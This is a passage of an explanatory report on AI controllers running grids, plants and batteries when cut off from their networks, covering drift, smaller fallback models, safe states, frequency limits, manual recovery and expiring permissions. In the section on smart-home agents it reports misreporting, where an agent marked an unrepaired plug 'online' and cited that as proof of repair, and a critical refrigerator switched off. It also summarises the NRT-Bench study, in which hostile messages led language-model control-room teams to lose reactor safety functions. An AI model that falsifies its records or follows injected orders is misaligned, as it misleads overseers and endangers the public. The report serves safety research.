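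This suggests that a controller that keeps a reserve can tolerate a poor forecast for days. It doesn't show that a controller can work without live readings, because only the demand figures changed, which were 37 of the learned controllers' 187 inputs. The controllers still received live readings of the load on every line, wind and solar output, and the level of the store. A real control centre that lost its view link would lose most of those readings too.

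Engineers can also design a controller to work with very few sensors. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) tested a controller on a model of a real German grid, with readings from only 10% of the grid's connection points. The controller reduced solar output, car charging and heat-pump demand to keep voltages and line loads within limits. It cut the total size of the violations by 98.9%, or by 98.8% with realistic sensor noise.

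Learned controllers can also work with little communication. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) compared voltage controllers with different amounts of communication, including one that used only its own voltage reading. All of them performed much better than no control. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* (2026), several learned agents shared control of the batteries in a small simulated grid. When some agents failed, costs rose only slightly because the others adapted. But that grid had a simple branching layout, and coordination is much harder in a network with loops.

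These results favour controllers designed from the start to work with little data, and may not apply to one that normally has a thousand readings and suddenly has a hundred. One approach is to estimate what is missing. *Actor-Identifier-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Model-Free Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) does this for sensor readings and commands that drop out at random, using a model of the plant's behaviour. Errors in the estimates accumulate until new measurements correct them, so this approach suits short gaps better than a gap of three days.

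Some decisions leave no time for estimation. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) describes a model that chooses which customers to disconnect to save the rest of the grid, and identifies data availability, delay and integrity as the method's main weakness. SCADA data typically arrives too slowly for emergency load shedding, so the response usually must be local.

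### When the plant no longer matches the model

Model drift happens whether or not the controller is connected. CISA and its partner agencies warn that a model can become less accurate as it receives data unlike its training data, and that changes to a production process can cause this. Such changes include blade wear and new turbine software on a wind farm, and deposits building up in a chemical plant's heat exchangers.

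Gradual changes like these rarely matter over three days, but they could over the three months of isolation that Australia asks operators to prepare for. An emergency can also change conditions abruptly. The storm that cuts the cable may bring winds that are rare in the training data, and a neighbouring power station may have shut down. The same event often causes both the cut and the unfamiliar conditions, so a controller's average performance in normal weeks is a poor guide to its performance during a cut.

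Hoppe and colleagues tested how an inaccurate grid model affects a controller. They added random errors, typically about 5%, to the recorded electrical properties of each line, then trained a controller on this incorrect grid and tested it on the correct one. It reduced violations by 79.6%, compared with 98.9% when the grid model was accurate. Of 726 cases that began with a violation, 301 still had one afterwards, up from 60 with the accurate model.

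Much of the trouble came from the part of the system that decides whether to act. It missed 0.3% of violations with an accurate grid model, 1.2% with noisy sensors, and 9.2% with the incorrect grid model. The errors seem to have made voltages look too high in training, so the controller intervened too little. The experiment represents bad records rather than ageing equipment, but in both cases the controller was trained on a system that differs from the one it controls.

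An on-site computer can detect drift without a network by comparing the model's predictions with measurements. If the model predicts 150 MW at the current wind speed and the wind farm produces 141, the prediction is about 6% too high. Engineers could decide in advance that control switches to fixed logic if the gap stays above 5% for an hour. CISA recommends such thresholds for returning to systems that don't use AI.

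Repairing the model is harder, because the vendor usually retrains it and tests the new version before installing it. The owner could let the model keep learning on site, but then nobody would have tested the version in control after two months. Freezing the model while the site is cut off and watching for drift is probably safer.

### A smaller model takes over

Meyer and Larmanjat argue for replacing the model because some equipment has to keep working when its connection fails. They recommend using a large cloud model, such as Google's Gemini, for complex reasoning while the network allows it. If the connection fails, vehicles, robots and other machines with enough power should switch to a smaller local model, such as Google's Gemma, which would receive the current context. Battery-powered sensors would run far smaller models that only do simple jobs such as spotting anomalies.

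The article also calls for fixed safety interlocks between the model and its tools, and a way to halt a misbehaving agent even when it is disconnected. It gives no measurements of how well the switch works. Google has a commercial interest in both kinds of model.

An obvious objection to Meyer and Larmanjat's proposal is that a smaller, weaker model takes over when supervision is weakest. Nobody outside can see its mistakes or overrule it, and the storm or attack that broke the connection may have made its job harder. Meyer and Larmanjat accept that interlocks limit the damage from a bad action but don't necessarily make one less likely, so their proposal depends heavily on how much worse the smaller model is.

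*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) provides some evidence, although from homes. The researchers connected nine language models to real home-automation software with simulated devices and tested them in simulated power cuts. Each model had to prepare for the outage, ration an electric car's battery during it, and afterwards return every device to its earlier state. The researchers tested each model with instructions they had written themselves, and again with a version that an automatic tool had rewritten to improve the results.

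| Model | Downloadable | Faults fixed, original instructions | Faults fixed, rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Yes | 94% | 94% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 82% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini | No | 81% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Yes | 76% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 56% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 37% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | Yes | 30% | 23% |
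| GPT-5 nano | No | 20% | 13% |

The number in some model names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Size was a poor guide to performance. Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model, which needs about 14 gigabytes of memory and can run on a home computer, fixed 94% of the faults. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, more than four times as large, fixed 56%. This partly answers the objection, because a well-chosen local model may lose little performance. But the owner has to test the exact model and instructions that will run during a cut. With the rewritten instructions, gpt-oss-20b's result fell from poor to almost nothing. Qwen saved more of the car's battery but met only 62% of critical demand, down from 84%.

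Some of the failures would be serious on an isolated site. One agent switched off a refrigerator that the system had labelled critical. Another could not reconnect a television plug, so it changed the plug's recorded status to "online" and later used that status as evidence that the repair had worked. An engineer returning to an unstaffed substation after three days would conclude from a record like that that the equipment was working.

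Language models have also struggled to repair simulated grids. In a test by Rojas and colleagues, an agent that used conventional grid solvers fully repaired 17 of 39 cases in which a fault had pushed the grid outside its limits, and it reduced total violations by 52.3%. That would be useful to an engineer who reviews the result, but it is not good enough for an agent working alone.

The owner can reduce the risk before the connection is cut. The local model could run all the time without controlling anything, while software compares its choices with the large model's. After a few months, the owner would know how often the two models disagree and in what weather. The owner could also restrict the local model, perhaps letting it set the wind farm's output between 130 and 150 MW instead of anywhere from 0 to 200.

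The owner could instead replace the large model with a simpler system that doesn't use AI. CISA and its partners want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, although manual control works only if staff have kept the skill. They also advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

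### Learned controllers in service

Google chose simpler automation as the backup for one of the first large industrial systems under AI control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the company let an AI run the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, a model in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors. It predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and chose the best combination that met its safety limits.

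The cloud system sent these settings to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, returning the plant to its conventional rules. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. If the connection to the model failed, a data centre would lose those savings but could still keep its computers cool.

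Google and DeepMind later applied the method to other buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live experiments at two commercial sites, with savings of about 9% and 13%. The researchers had to adapt the method to limited data and to each site's constraints, which suggests that success at one plant does not automatically transfer to another.

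In a trial in January and February 2022, Yokogawa's AI controlled part of a distillation process for 35 days in a row at what is now the ENEOS Materials plant. After that trial, the plant began using AI control regularly, and the larger system at Fadhili was installed.

These cases show that a narrow learned controller can run real equipment for months or years. The ENEOS Materials trial lasted much longer than a 72-hour cut, and the regular use that followed covered every season, which is some evidence against rapid drift. But these controllers had live sensor readings, working safety systems and staff who could step in. Neither Google nor Yokogawa has published a comparable record of a controller that lost them.

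### A language-model team under hostile messages

An intruder who can send messages to an agent may be able to make it do damage. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated nuclear power plant. Five agents formed the control-room team: a senior operator in command, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator and a safety adviser. In each run, one language model played all five roles.

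The simulator tracked 14 quantities, such as pressure and temperature, and six critical safety functions, including removing heat from the reactor core and containing radioactivity. An ordinary program calculated the state of each function after every step. If any function was lost, the run ended and the attack counted as a success, so no one had to judge whether an agent's words were harmful. The attacker could send up to ten messages per session but could not control the plant directly. High-impact actions needed approval from a simple program that stood in for a human, and the simulator blocked some actions completely.

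The researchers replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a safety function in 8.7% of sessions, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5 35B in 11.4%, and Gemma 4 26B in 12.1%. The recorded messages did not adapt to the replies they received. The researchers also generated fresh attacks against two of the models, in 574 sessions each. Against these attacks, GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7% of sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5%. The two sets of attacks differed in other ways, but the replay results probably understate what a determined attacker could do.

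Fifty of the 149 attacks defeated at least one of the four models, but none defeated all four. Requiring all four to approve an action might therefore have stopped every attack in the set. Lee and colleagues treat this as a best case, since an attacker could adapt, and using four models would cost more and take longer.

The safety adviser helped one model and seemed to hurt another. With the plant running normally and all ten optional safeguards on, adding the adviser lowered GPT-5.4 mini's failure rate from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the logs, the Claude adviser approved many false requests that the GPT adviser rejected. These figures come from a single configuration and a single random seed (the number that fixes a program's chance choices), so their exact size is uncertain. Still, operators who plan to switch models when the connection is cut risk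 finding that safeguards that work with the cloud model may not work with its replacement.

NRT-Bench tests manipulation without disconnecting the team, which kept its plant readings and its approval program throughout. A complete cut would block most outside messages, which could make this kind of attack harder. A partial cut could make it easier, because the team may be unable to check with head office that an urgent order is real. The simulator is also abstract and entirely text-based, and all four models are small, so stronger models may do better. However, small models are the most likely to run on site, and anyone can download two of the four.

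### Seventy-two hours of decisions

Even a very low error rate adds up when nobody is checking. A controller that makes one decision every five minutes, as Google's cooling system did, makes 12 an hour and 864 in 72 hours. If each decision has the same independent probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^864

A 90-day isolation contains 25,920 decisions, and the same formula applies with that number as the exponent.

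| Error rate per decision | Chance of at least one error in 72 hours | In 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.9% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 8% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 58% | Over 99.9% |

Most errors would not cause an accident. For example, running a wind farm at 145 MW when 140 MW would have been better hardly matters. The damage depends on how large an error is, how long it lasts and whether a relay or other safeguard limits its effect.

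The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely during a cut. A controller with an old forecast may repeat the same mistake until the weather changes. Suppose the average error rate is still 0.1%, but errors come in hour-long runs of 12. The chance of any error in 72 hours falls from 58% to about 7%, but a run of errors is much more likely to do damage than a single one. In Hu and colleagues' simulated grid, a line disconnects after 30 minutes of overload, so an hour of bad decisions would trip it, while a single bad five-minute decision would not.

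A supervising operator who notices the problem after ten minutes stops the controller after two bad decisions instead of 12, and the line stays connected. Without an operator, some device on the site has to stop it.

To use the table, an engineer needs to know the controller's error rate, and low rates take a long time to measure. By a standard statistical rule, it takes about 30,000 decisions without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%. At one decision every five minutes, that takes 104 days. An error-free run of 35 days would only show that the rate is probably below 0.03%.

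Simulators can produce those decisions faster and can remove data without endangering anyone. *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations* (2026) includes a simulated grid in which three of the 14 substations have no voltage sensor, so language-model agents have to work out some values they cannot read. However, these sensors are missing from the start, rather than failing while the agent is in control.

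The US government can now run harder tests. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, a testbed the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to evaluate language models and agents in power systems and OT. It extends Mjölnir, which the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced in April. A useful experiment would run an agent for 72 simulated hours with all its links, then repeat those hours with one link cut at a time. The differences in its decisions would show which links it most needs.

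## Whether stopping is safe when contact is lost

Whether a device on site should stop when it detects a lost link or a run of bad decisions depends on what it controls. Stopping is the obvious response, and it suits a conveyor belt. But at a waterworks it can send untreated water to people's taps, and at a hospital running on its own generators it causes a blackout.

Stopping an AI controller also does not necessarily stop the equipment. If an agent has set a pump to 80% and someone switches the agent off, the pump keeps running at 80%. Atos, which sells industrial security, argues in its article *Securing agentic AI in OT and critical infrastructure* that staff who can halt an agent must also know how to return the equipment to a safe state, and that the halt must work when outside services are down. Atos gives no test results, but the pump example supports the first point.

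### Safe states and "fail closed"

A safe state is a condition that equipment can enter and stay in without unacceptable harm. Some equipment can't enter a safe state quickly. An airliner is in one when parked at the gate, but from cruising altitude it may need half an hour to reach the ground. Other equipment can't stay in a safe state for long. A freezer full of vaccines is safe without power for only a few hours.

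Fail-safe equipment goes to a safe state when something breaks, ideally without needing power or a signal. On a gas burner, a spring shuts the fuel valve if the electricity fails. Fail-operational equipment keeps working after a failure, perhaps less well, because stopping would be dangerous. An airliner's flight controls run on several computers so that the aircraft can keep flying if one fails. This costs more because the spare computers need their own power and sensors.

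Engineers from different trades can easily misunderstand each other over the phrase "fail closed". In computing, a system that fails closed refuses access when it breaks. In a process plant, a valve that fails closed shuts off the flow, which is right for fuel but usually wrong for cooling water. In electrical work, a closed switch lets current through, so a circuit breaker that stays closed keeps the power on.

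Failing closed in the computing sense, which means refusing any request that can't be checked, can cause physical trouble if nobody thinks it through. Suppose an agent at a chemical plant opens a valve to fill a tank and plans to shut it ten minutes later. After two minutes the link fails. When the agent tries to shut the valve, the policy runtime gets no answer from its central server, so it fails closed and refuses the request. The tank had room for 25 cubic metres and fills at 2 cubic metres a minute, so it overflows two and a half minutes after the agent tried to shut the valve.

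From the security team's point of view, the runtime worked perfectly. To prevent the spill, engineers could give the runtime a short list of actions it always allows, such as shutting that valve, and fit a level switch that shuts the valve without needing approval. They have to write a separate list for each piece of equipment, because shutting a cooling valve could be the agent's most dangerous action.

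### Five responses on five kinds of equipment

Engineers have five main ways to respond to lost contact: stop the equipment, hold the last setpoint, move to a fallback setting, hand over to conventional automation, or hand over to people. A fallback setting is a value or mode fixed in advance, such as running a pump at 40%. Conventional automation keeps reacting to measurements, for example by speeding up the pump when more water flows past.

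| Equipment | Stop | Hold last setpoint | Fallback setting | Conventional automation | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | Safe for the feed, dangerous for the cooling | Risky if the heat output changes | Feed off, cooling on | Works | Work if already on site |
| Water dosing | Safe only if the water stops too | Dose drifts as the flow changes | Tolerable while the flow is steady | Works | Work if stored water lasts until they arrive |
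| Nuclear reactor after shutdown | Dangerous for the cooling | Works while pumps have power | Full cooling | Works while pumps have power | Needed as a backup |
| Grid battery | Safe for the power flow, dangerous for protection | Works until full or empty | Zero output is often acceptable | Works | Too slow to steady the grid |
| Hospital on its own supply | Blackout | Fails when demand changes | Fails when demand changes | Essential | Too slow to hold the frequency |

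In the chemical reactor, suppose a plant slowly feeds one chemical into a vessel holding another, and the reaction gives off heat. Stopping the feed is sensible, but the material already inside keeps reacting. If the vessel holds 5 tonnes of liquid, each kilogram takes 2 kilojoules to warm by one degree, and the reaction releases 100 kilowatts, then without cooling the temperature rises by

100 ÷ (5,000 × 2) = 0.01 °C per second

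or 0.6 °C a minute. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C, so the warming accelerates. The cooling and the stirrer have to keep running after everything else has stopped.

The effect of holding the last setting depends on what the AI was controlling. If it chose a temperature target, the local controller keeps adjusting the cooling valve to meet it. If the AI moved the valve itself, as an AI does at the ENEOS Materials plant, there is no target to hold, so the valve would freeze in position and nothing would respond when the reaction sped up. An owner who moves from setpoint adjustment to direct control therefore loses a built-in fallback.

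Suppose a pump at a waterworks adds 1 kilogram of chlorine an hour to a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, a dose of 1 milligram per litre. If the flow drops to 400 cubic metres an hour overnight and the pump keeps the same rate, the dose rises to 2.5 milligrams per litre. If the flow rises to 2,000 in the morning, the dose falls to 0.5, which may be too little to disinfect the water. A simple local controller that keeps the dose in proportion to the flow prevents both problems. The operator could also stop the water and the chlorine together and supply customers from a reservoir. If the reservoir holds 5,000 cubic metres and the town uses 10,000 a day, stopping is safe for 12 hours.

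A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but its fuel keeps producing heat. A day after shutdown, a reactor that ran at 3,000 MW of heat still produces about 0.5% of that, or 15 MW, enough to boil away roughly 24 tonnes of water an hour. At Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but their fuel melted because the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling. The chain reaction should therefore be fail-safe and the cooling fail-operational. Holding the last cooling rate works for longer here than in the other examples, because the heat only decreases after shutdown.

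A grid battery can usually stop charging or discharging without damage. Holding the last setpoint works only for a limited time. For example, a battery discharging at 50 MW with 100 MWh left will be empty in two hours. Many owners set a default output limit that applies when contact is lost. But a battery still contains a lot of energy when no power flows, so someone or something has to keep monitoring it.

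A fire at the Victorian Big Battery in Australia in July 2021 showed that switching equipment off can also disable its protection. Two of the battery's container-sized units, Tesla Megapacks, burned out completely while its builders were still bringing it into service. Energy Safe Victoria's *Statement of Technical Findings Fire at the Victorian Big Battery* (2021) concluded that coolant had most likely leaked inside one unit and caused a short circuit, and that the resulting fire spread to the unit beside it. Staff had correctly used a key to switch the first unit to an offline mode because they no longer needed it for the tests. This also shut down the unit's monitoring, cooling and protection system, including a controller that could have fired a fuse to disconnect the faulty part.

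The control centre received no alarms. The SCADA system took 24 hours to connect fully to a new unit, and this one had been in service for only 13 when staff turned the key. Energy Safe Victoria found that without these problems, people or automatic systems would probably have caught and contained the fault. The protection controller now stays on when someone turns the key, and the SCADA connection takes an hour. No AI was involved, and no link failed by accident. But a designer who programs an AI-run battery to "switch off" when it loses contact could make the same mistake. (The regulator also wrote that the two units "failed safely despite total loss", which shows how much the word "safe" depends on whose losses count.)

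A hospital that runs on its own generators forms an electrical island, with no outside supply to make up a shortfall. Stopping the generators would therefore cause the power loss that the system is meant to prevent. Holding their output fixed also fails, because if it stays at 2 MW while the hospital's demand rises to 2.2 MW, the frequency immediately starts to fall.

Conventional automation is the best choice in all five cases, but it has to do something different in each one, so it can't serve as a universal rule. It cuts the feed in the chemical reactor, adjusts dosing to the flow at the waterworks, and keeps pumps running in the nuclear plant. It also needs working sensors. If the waterworks loses its flow meter along with its network, the dosing controller has to use a fixed rate or stop the water. The hospital has no such fallback, so it needs duplicate sensors and generators.

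Engineers can also use these responses in sequence. A battery might hold its last setpoint for a minute, in case the link comes back, then reduce its output to zero over the next five minutes while its local controller still responds to grid frequency. Someone could inspect it the next morning. Each step needs its own time limit, based on how quickly harm could develop.

### How long an island has before its frequency collapses

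Harm develops fastest in a small grid that suddenly loses a source of power. The generators briefly make up the difference from the energy in their own spinning parts, and they slow down as they give it up. Since the frequency follows their speed, it falls as well. The initial rate is

rate of change = f₀ × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is the power lost. S is the combined capacity of the running generators in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to the megawatt. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds the energy in the spinning parts could supply that full capacity.

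Take a 50-hertz island with 500 MVA of generators and an inertia constant of 4 seconds. The spinning parts hold 500 × 4 = 2,000 megajoules. If the island loses a 50 MW solar farm, the frequency falls at

50 × 50 ÷ (2 × 4 × 500) = 0.625 hertz per second

The frequency drops by one hertz in 1.6 seconds if nothing responds. On mainland Europe's grid, which normally runs at 50 hertz, relays start to disconnect customers automatically at about 49 hertz.

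A hospital has even less time. Diesel generators have light moving parts, so an inertia constant of 1 second is plausible. If a hospital with 2 MVA of generators switches on equipment that draws 0.2 MW, the frequency falls at 2.5 hertz per second and drops by one hertz in 0.4 seconds. Solar panels and batteries have no spinning parts and contribute to inertia only if their electronics imitate it, so replacing half of an island's generators with them may make its frequency fall about twice as fast.

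In practice the generators do respond. Under the droop rule described earlier, with a droop of 5%, the 500 MVA island's generators would together add the missing 50 MW once the frequency had fallen by

50 × 0.05 × 50 ÷ 500 = 0.25 hertz

The generators need 50 MW of spare capacity to stabilize the frequency at 49.75 hertz. Steam turbines take several seconds to raise their output, so the frequency would first dip well below that level. A battery can act in a fraction of a second and reduce the dip. One generator can then bring the frequency back to exactly 50 hertz by adjusting its output to hold a constant speed, which engineers call isochronous control.

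Remote approval doesn't fit into this sequence. A person who needs 30 seconds to read and answer a request is nearly twenty times too slow for the 1.6-second limit. A central server that replies in 0.2 seconds could meet the limit if all goes well, but if one message is lost and the software waits a second before retrying, most of the time is gone. If the link is down, no approval arrives, and a policy runtime that fails closed would block the battery from saving the island.

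Any action that has to happen within seconds therefore needs permission already stored on site and a device that can carry it out without waiting for a language model. Slower decisions can wait for approval. The chemical reactor without cooling leaves some minutes to respond, and the town with a full reservoir has half a day. An engineer can sort an agent's possible actions by comparing the time until harm with the time a reply takes to arrive, including at least one retry.

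Grid companies already keep frequency control local. FERC (2017), the US federal energy regulator, studied how eight North American companies would restart the grid after a blackout if they had also lost SCADA. All eight said frequency control did not depend on SCADA, because operators at the power stations use the plant's own equipment and talk to the control centre by phone. If the generator holding an island's frequency failed, another would take over.

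### Handing control to people

Handing control to people works well when they are already on site, but many wind farms, substations and pumping stations have no staff, so a crew has to drive there first. Suppose a control centre takes 10 minutes to notice the lost link and 20 to find a crew, the crew drives for 90 minutes, and the diagnosis takes another 15. Nobody touches the equipment for two and a quarter hours. If the same failure affects fifty sites and the company has ten crews, each crew has five sites to visit. At two hours per site, each crew's last site waits more than eight hours.

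The best evidence that manual recovery can work comes from Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies and opened breakers at more than 50 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes how the companies took their SCADA systems offline and sent engineers to operate the substations by hand. They restored power within six hours. The attackers had also cut the backup power to some of the companies' phone systems and data centres, and at one company they flooded the call centre with calls so customers could not report outages.

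A local distribution grid that loses contact with its control center goes on supplying power until something opens a breaker. In Ukraine, the attackers opened breakers on purpose, and the disconnection itself did not cause the blackout. In *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, an analyst at SANS, a security training institute, reports having seen many SCADA systems fail without an outage. An AI agent with permission to open breakers could therefore cause an outage by mistake after losing contact, whereas the loss of an agent that only gives advice would leave the power on.

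Ukraine's crews could do their task by hand because a breaker stays closed once someone closes it, leaving the crew free to drive to the next substation. A process that needs a correction every few minutes would need a person at each site until contact was restored. The breakers also still had manual controls, and the staff knew how to use them. SANS warns that companies more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their grids by hand.

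Even Ukraine's recovery was incomplete. The attack had ruined the devices that let control centres operate the breakers remotely, and Idaho National Laboratory reports that the companies were still running the substations by hand more than two months later. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) describes the grids as still constrained after the power came back, and advises companies to prepare to run a damaged grid as several smaller islands until they can replace lost equipment. Some companies in FERC's study would do the same after a cyberattack if they weren't sure they had removed the cause, to avoid a second wide blackout. Smaller islands limit how far a failure spreads, but each has less inertia, so its frequency falls faster when it loses a given power station.

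The North American companies were confident that they could match the Ukrainian recovery. All eight told FERC that they could carry out their restoration plans without SCADA, though more slowly and with more people in the field. Most had never included a loss of SCADA in their restoration exercises. The study covered volunteers considered competent and was based on their documents and interviews, so it may overstate the industry's readiness.

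The few companies that had practised found gaps. Companies planned to send line workers and construction staff to read meters at unfamiliar substations, and the exercises showed that these workers needed checklists and regular refresher training. One company made videos of individual substations for staff who rarely visited them. Crews might also need security escorts. All the companies would depend much more on voice calls, but mobile networks could be overloaded in a large blackout, and satellite phones add a delay that makes conversation awkward. Substation batteries might also run flat before anyone arrived, leaving the local equipment without power.

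### What the grid's own rule requires

*Loss of Control Center Functionality* (EOP-008), a binding reliability standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires grid operators to have a backup for their main control centre that can be fully operational within two hours. They also need a written plan for managing the risk to the grid until the backup is fully operational. Once a year, they must test the changeover and run the backup for at least two hours.

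The current version, EOP-008-2, gained federal approval in January 2018, and FERC still listed it as approved in 2025. A revision doesn't seem close. NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), an August draft, lists nine projects to finish before NERC changes how it writes standards, and none of them revises EOP-008. NERC expects AI tools, cloud technology and large computing loads to take up most of the work over the next three years.

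The grid reliability standard EOP-008 allows two hours to get a backup control center ready. That is a reasonable limit for people who have to drive to another building, but it makes sense only because relays and generator controls keep the grid stable while nobody is supervising it. An AI controller that acted every five minutes would make 24 decisions in that time. EOP-008 requires a plan for the interval but doesn't limit what automatic systems may do during it.

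The standard also requires that the main centre and the backup not depend on each other, but its wording doesn't address something they both depend on. If operators in both buildings used the same language model in the same vendor's data centre, one failure could remove it from both, even though the centres met the requirement. An operator who relied on that model for essential work would need a separate substitute to get the benefit the rule intends.

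EOP-008 covers only the organisations that run the grid, not power stations, factories or waterworks. The annual test is also much shorter than a three-month isolation, so a backup that works for two hours may still fail in the second week, when fuel runs low or staff are exhausted.

### When the older system is gone

For AI in particular, the main official advice, from CISA and its partners, is to keep traditional automation or manual control as a fallback. They also want the AI to fail "without disrupting critical operations", and they ask owners to include steps for bypassing or replacing it in their existing safety and emergency procedures. The guidance is voluntary and lets owners choose between automation and manual control.

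The speed of the process often determines whether the owner can rely on manual control or needs automation. Even a well-trained operator cannot hold a hospital's frequency by hand with 0.4 seconds to react. Manual control is realistic for the waterworks with 12 hours of stored water, or for a chemical plant with a full crew. The owner of an unstaffed site needs automation if harm can develop before someone can drive there.

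The advice to revert works best where an owner has added an AI on top of a control system that still runs, as Google did with its data-centre cooling. It works much less well if the owner has removed the old controller to save money, or built a new plant around the AI from the start. Reverting then means designing, installing and testing a second control system, which the owner may not have budgeted for. If the AI does a job that conventional automation never managed, the only fallback may be human operators.

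An old controller that is still installed can also fail at handover. After months idle, it may start from a stored valve position of 35% when the AI has the valve at 60%, and the sudden movement could upset the process. Engineers normally prevent this by making the idle controller follow the live valve position. The controller's settings can also be out of date if the plant has changed since anyone last tuned it.

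The AI may also have moved the process to a point the conventional controller cannot hold. Suppose a chemical reactor shuts down automatically at 90 °C. The AI runs it at 88 °C because the yield is better there, and keeps the temperature within one degree of that target. The conventional controller can only keep it within four degrees, so soon after it takes over at 88 °C the temperature could pass 90 °C and trigger an emergency shutdown. The owner could limit the AI to 85 °C or below, which gives up some of the extra yield during normal operation. Or the handover could start by cooling the reactor to 85 °C, if there is time and the cooling still works.

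Manual skills fade in much the same way. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. It recommends training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. The problem gets worse when the AI works well, because operators who rarely need to step in, as at the Fadhili gas plant, get little practice.

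Drills can replace only some of that practice, because each crew gets few turns. If a plant has five crews and runs by hand for one shift every three months, each crew gets a turn once every 15 months. New staff could work there for more than a year before they ran the process by hand. Simulators let staff practise more often and rehearse failures that would be too dangerous to create in the real plant.

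An owner can test fairly cheaply whether the advice holds at a particular site. On a quiet day, with full staff and the safety systems working, engineers could switch off the AI without telling the control room exactly when, and measure how long the process stays within its limits. If the process leaves those limits before the conventional system or a crew can take over, the site has no working fallback, even if its procedures describe one. The engineers could then add local automation or keep the AI further from the limits, and repeat the test.

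## Permissions that expire, and the limits of revoking them remotely

An owner with a working fallback still has to decide when the AI must hand control to it. Head office can withdraw the AI's permission at any moment while the network is up. It can't reach the site when the network is down, so the permission has to end by a rule already in place there.

Suppose a battery can charge or discharge at up to 10 MW and holds 40 MWh when full. A language-model agent on the site chooses the output, and a policy runtime checks each change before it reaches the battery's local controller. At 6 p.m. the battery holds 30 MWh. The owner has scheduled it to discharge at 6 MW until 9 p.m., which would leave 12 MWh for the night.

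### What the agent is and what it may do

| Term | Meaning | On the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Proof of which software is making a request | The agent's digital certificate |
| Permission | A right to take some kind of action | The agent may change the battery's output |
| Authority envelope | The explicit set of actions and numerical ranges that a controller may use | Any output from 4 to 8 MW |
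| Lease | A permission that lapses at a set time unless someone renews it | The right to change the output ends at 8 p.m. |
| Revocation | Withdrawal of a permission before it lapses | Head office ends the right at 6:10 p.m. |

Confusing an agent's identity with its permission to act is easy, and can cause harm when a site is cut off from central oversight. A certificate that proves identity often lasts a year. If the runtime lets any agent with a valid certificate change the output, the agent in effect has permission to do so for up to a year.

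*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that controls what AI agents can do when they help run a cloud network. Each request carries the agent's identity, the identity of the person who delegated the work, and details such as the incident that prompted it. The system allows an action only if all of these permit it. Agents can read from network devices but cannot change them, so they pass any change they propose to a fixed workflow that people have already reviewed.

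Over eight months with more than 20 agents, the system recorded no unauthorised changes and blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. That is a good record on real equipment, but it mostly shows that agents without the right to change devices did not change them. The design also requires the delegating person to have an active session, which the researchers accept is a problem for incidents after hours. An agent at an unstaffed battery would lose its rights whenever that person logged off or the link failed.

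An envelope can also vary with conditions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates the authority ceiling, which is the most an owner will ever allow, from what current evidence justifies. The battery's owner might set a ceiling of 10 MW in either direction but narrow the envelope to between 4 and 8 MW in a storm, because nobody has tested the agent in one.

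A power range alone is a weak limit, since the agent could swing the output between 4 and 8 MW every few seconds without leaving the range. The owner would normally also limit how fast the output may change and set a minimum level of charge. A separate check is still needed to confirm that 8 MW is physically safe at that moment.

### Three rules for a cut

Suppose the link fails at 6 p.m. At 6:10 head office discovers a fault in the agent and withdraws its permission, but the message cannot reach the battery. At 6:15 the agent asks to raise the battery's output from 6 to 7 MW.

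The runtime could refuse everything, as Faramesh, a policy runtime for agents, does. In *Faramesh*, its developer, Fatmi (2026), reports a test on one computer in which it denied or postponed the action in all 200 cases where a check timed out or someone had used the kill switch. At the battery, this rule gives head office the result it wanted at 6:10. But refusing changes also leaves the battery discharging at 6 MW past 9 p.m., so it would be empty by 11, with the night's reserve gone. Refusal is therefore only useful if the local controller also moves to a fallback setting.

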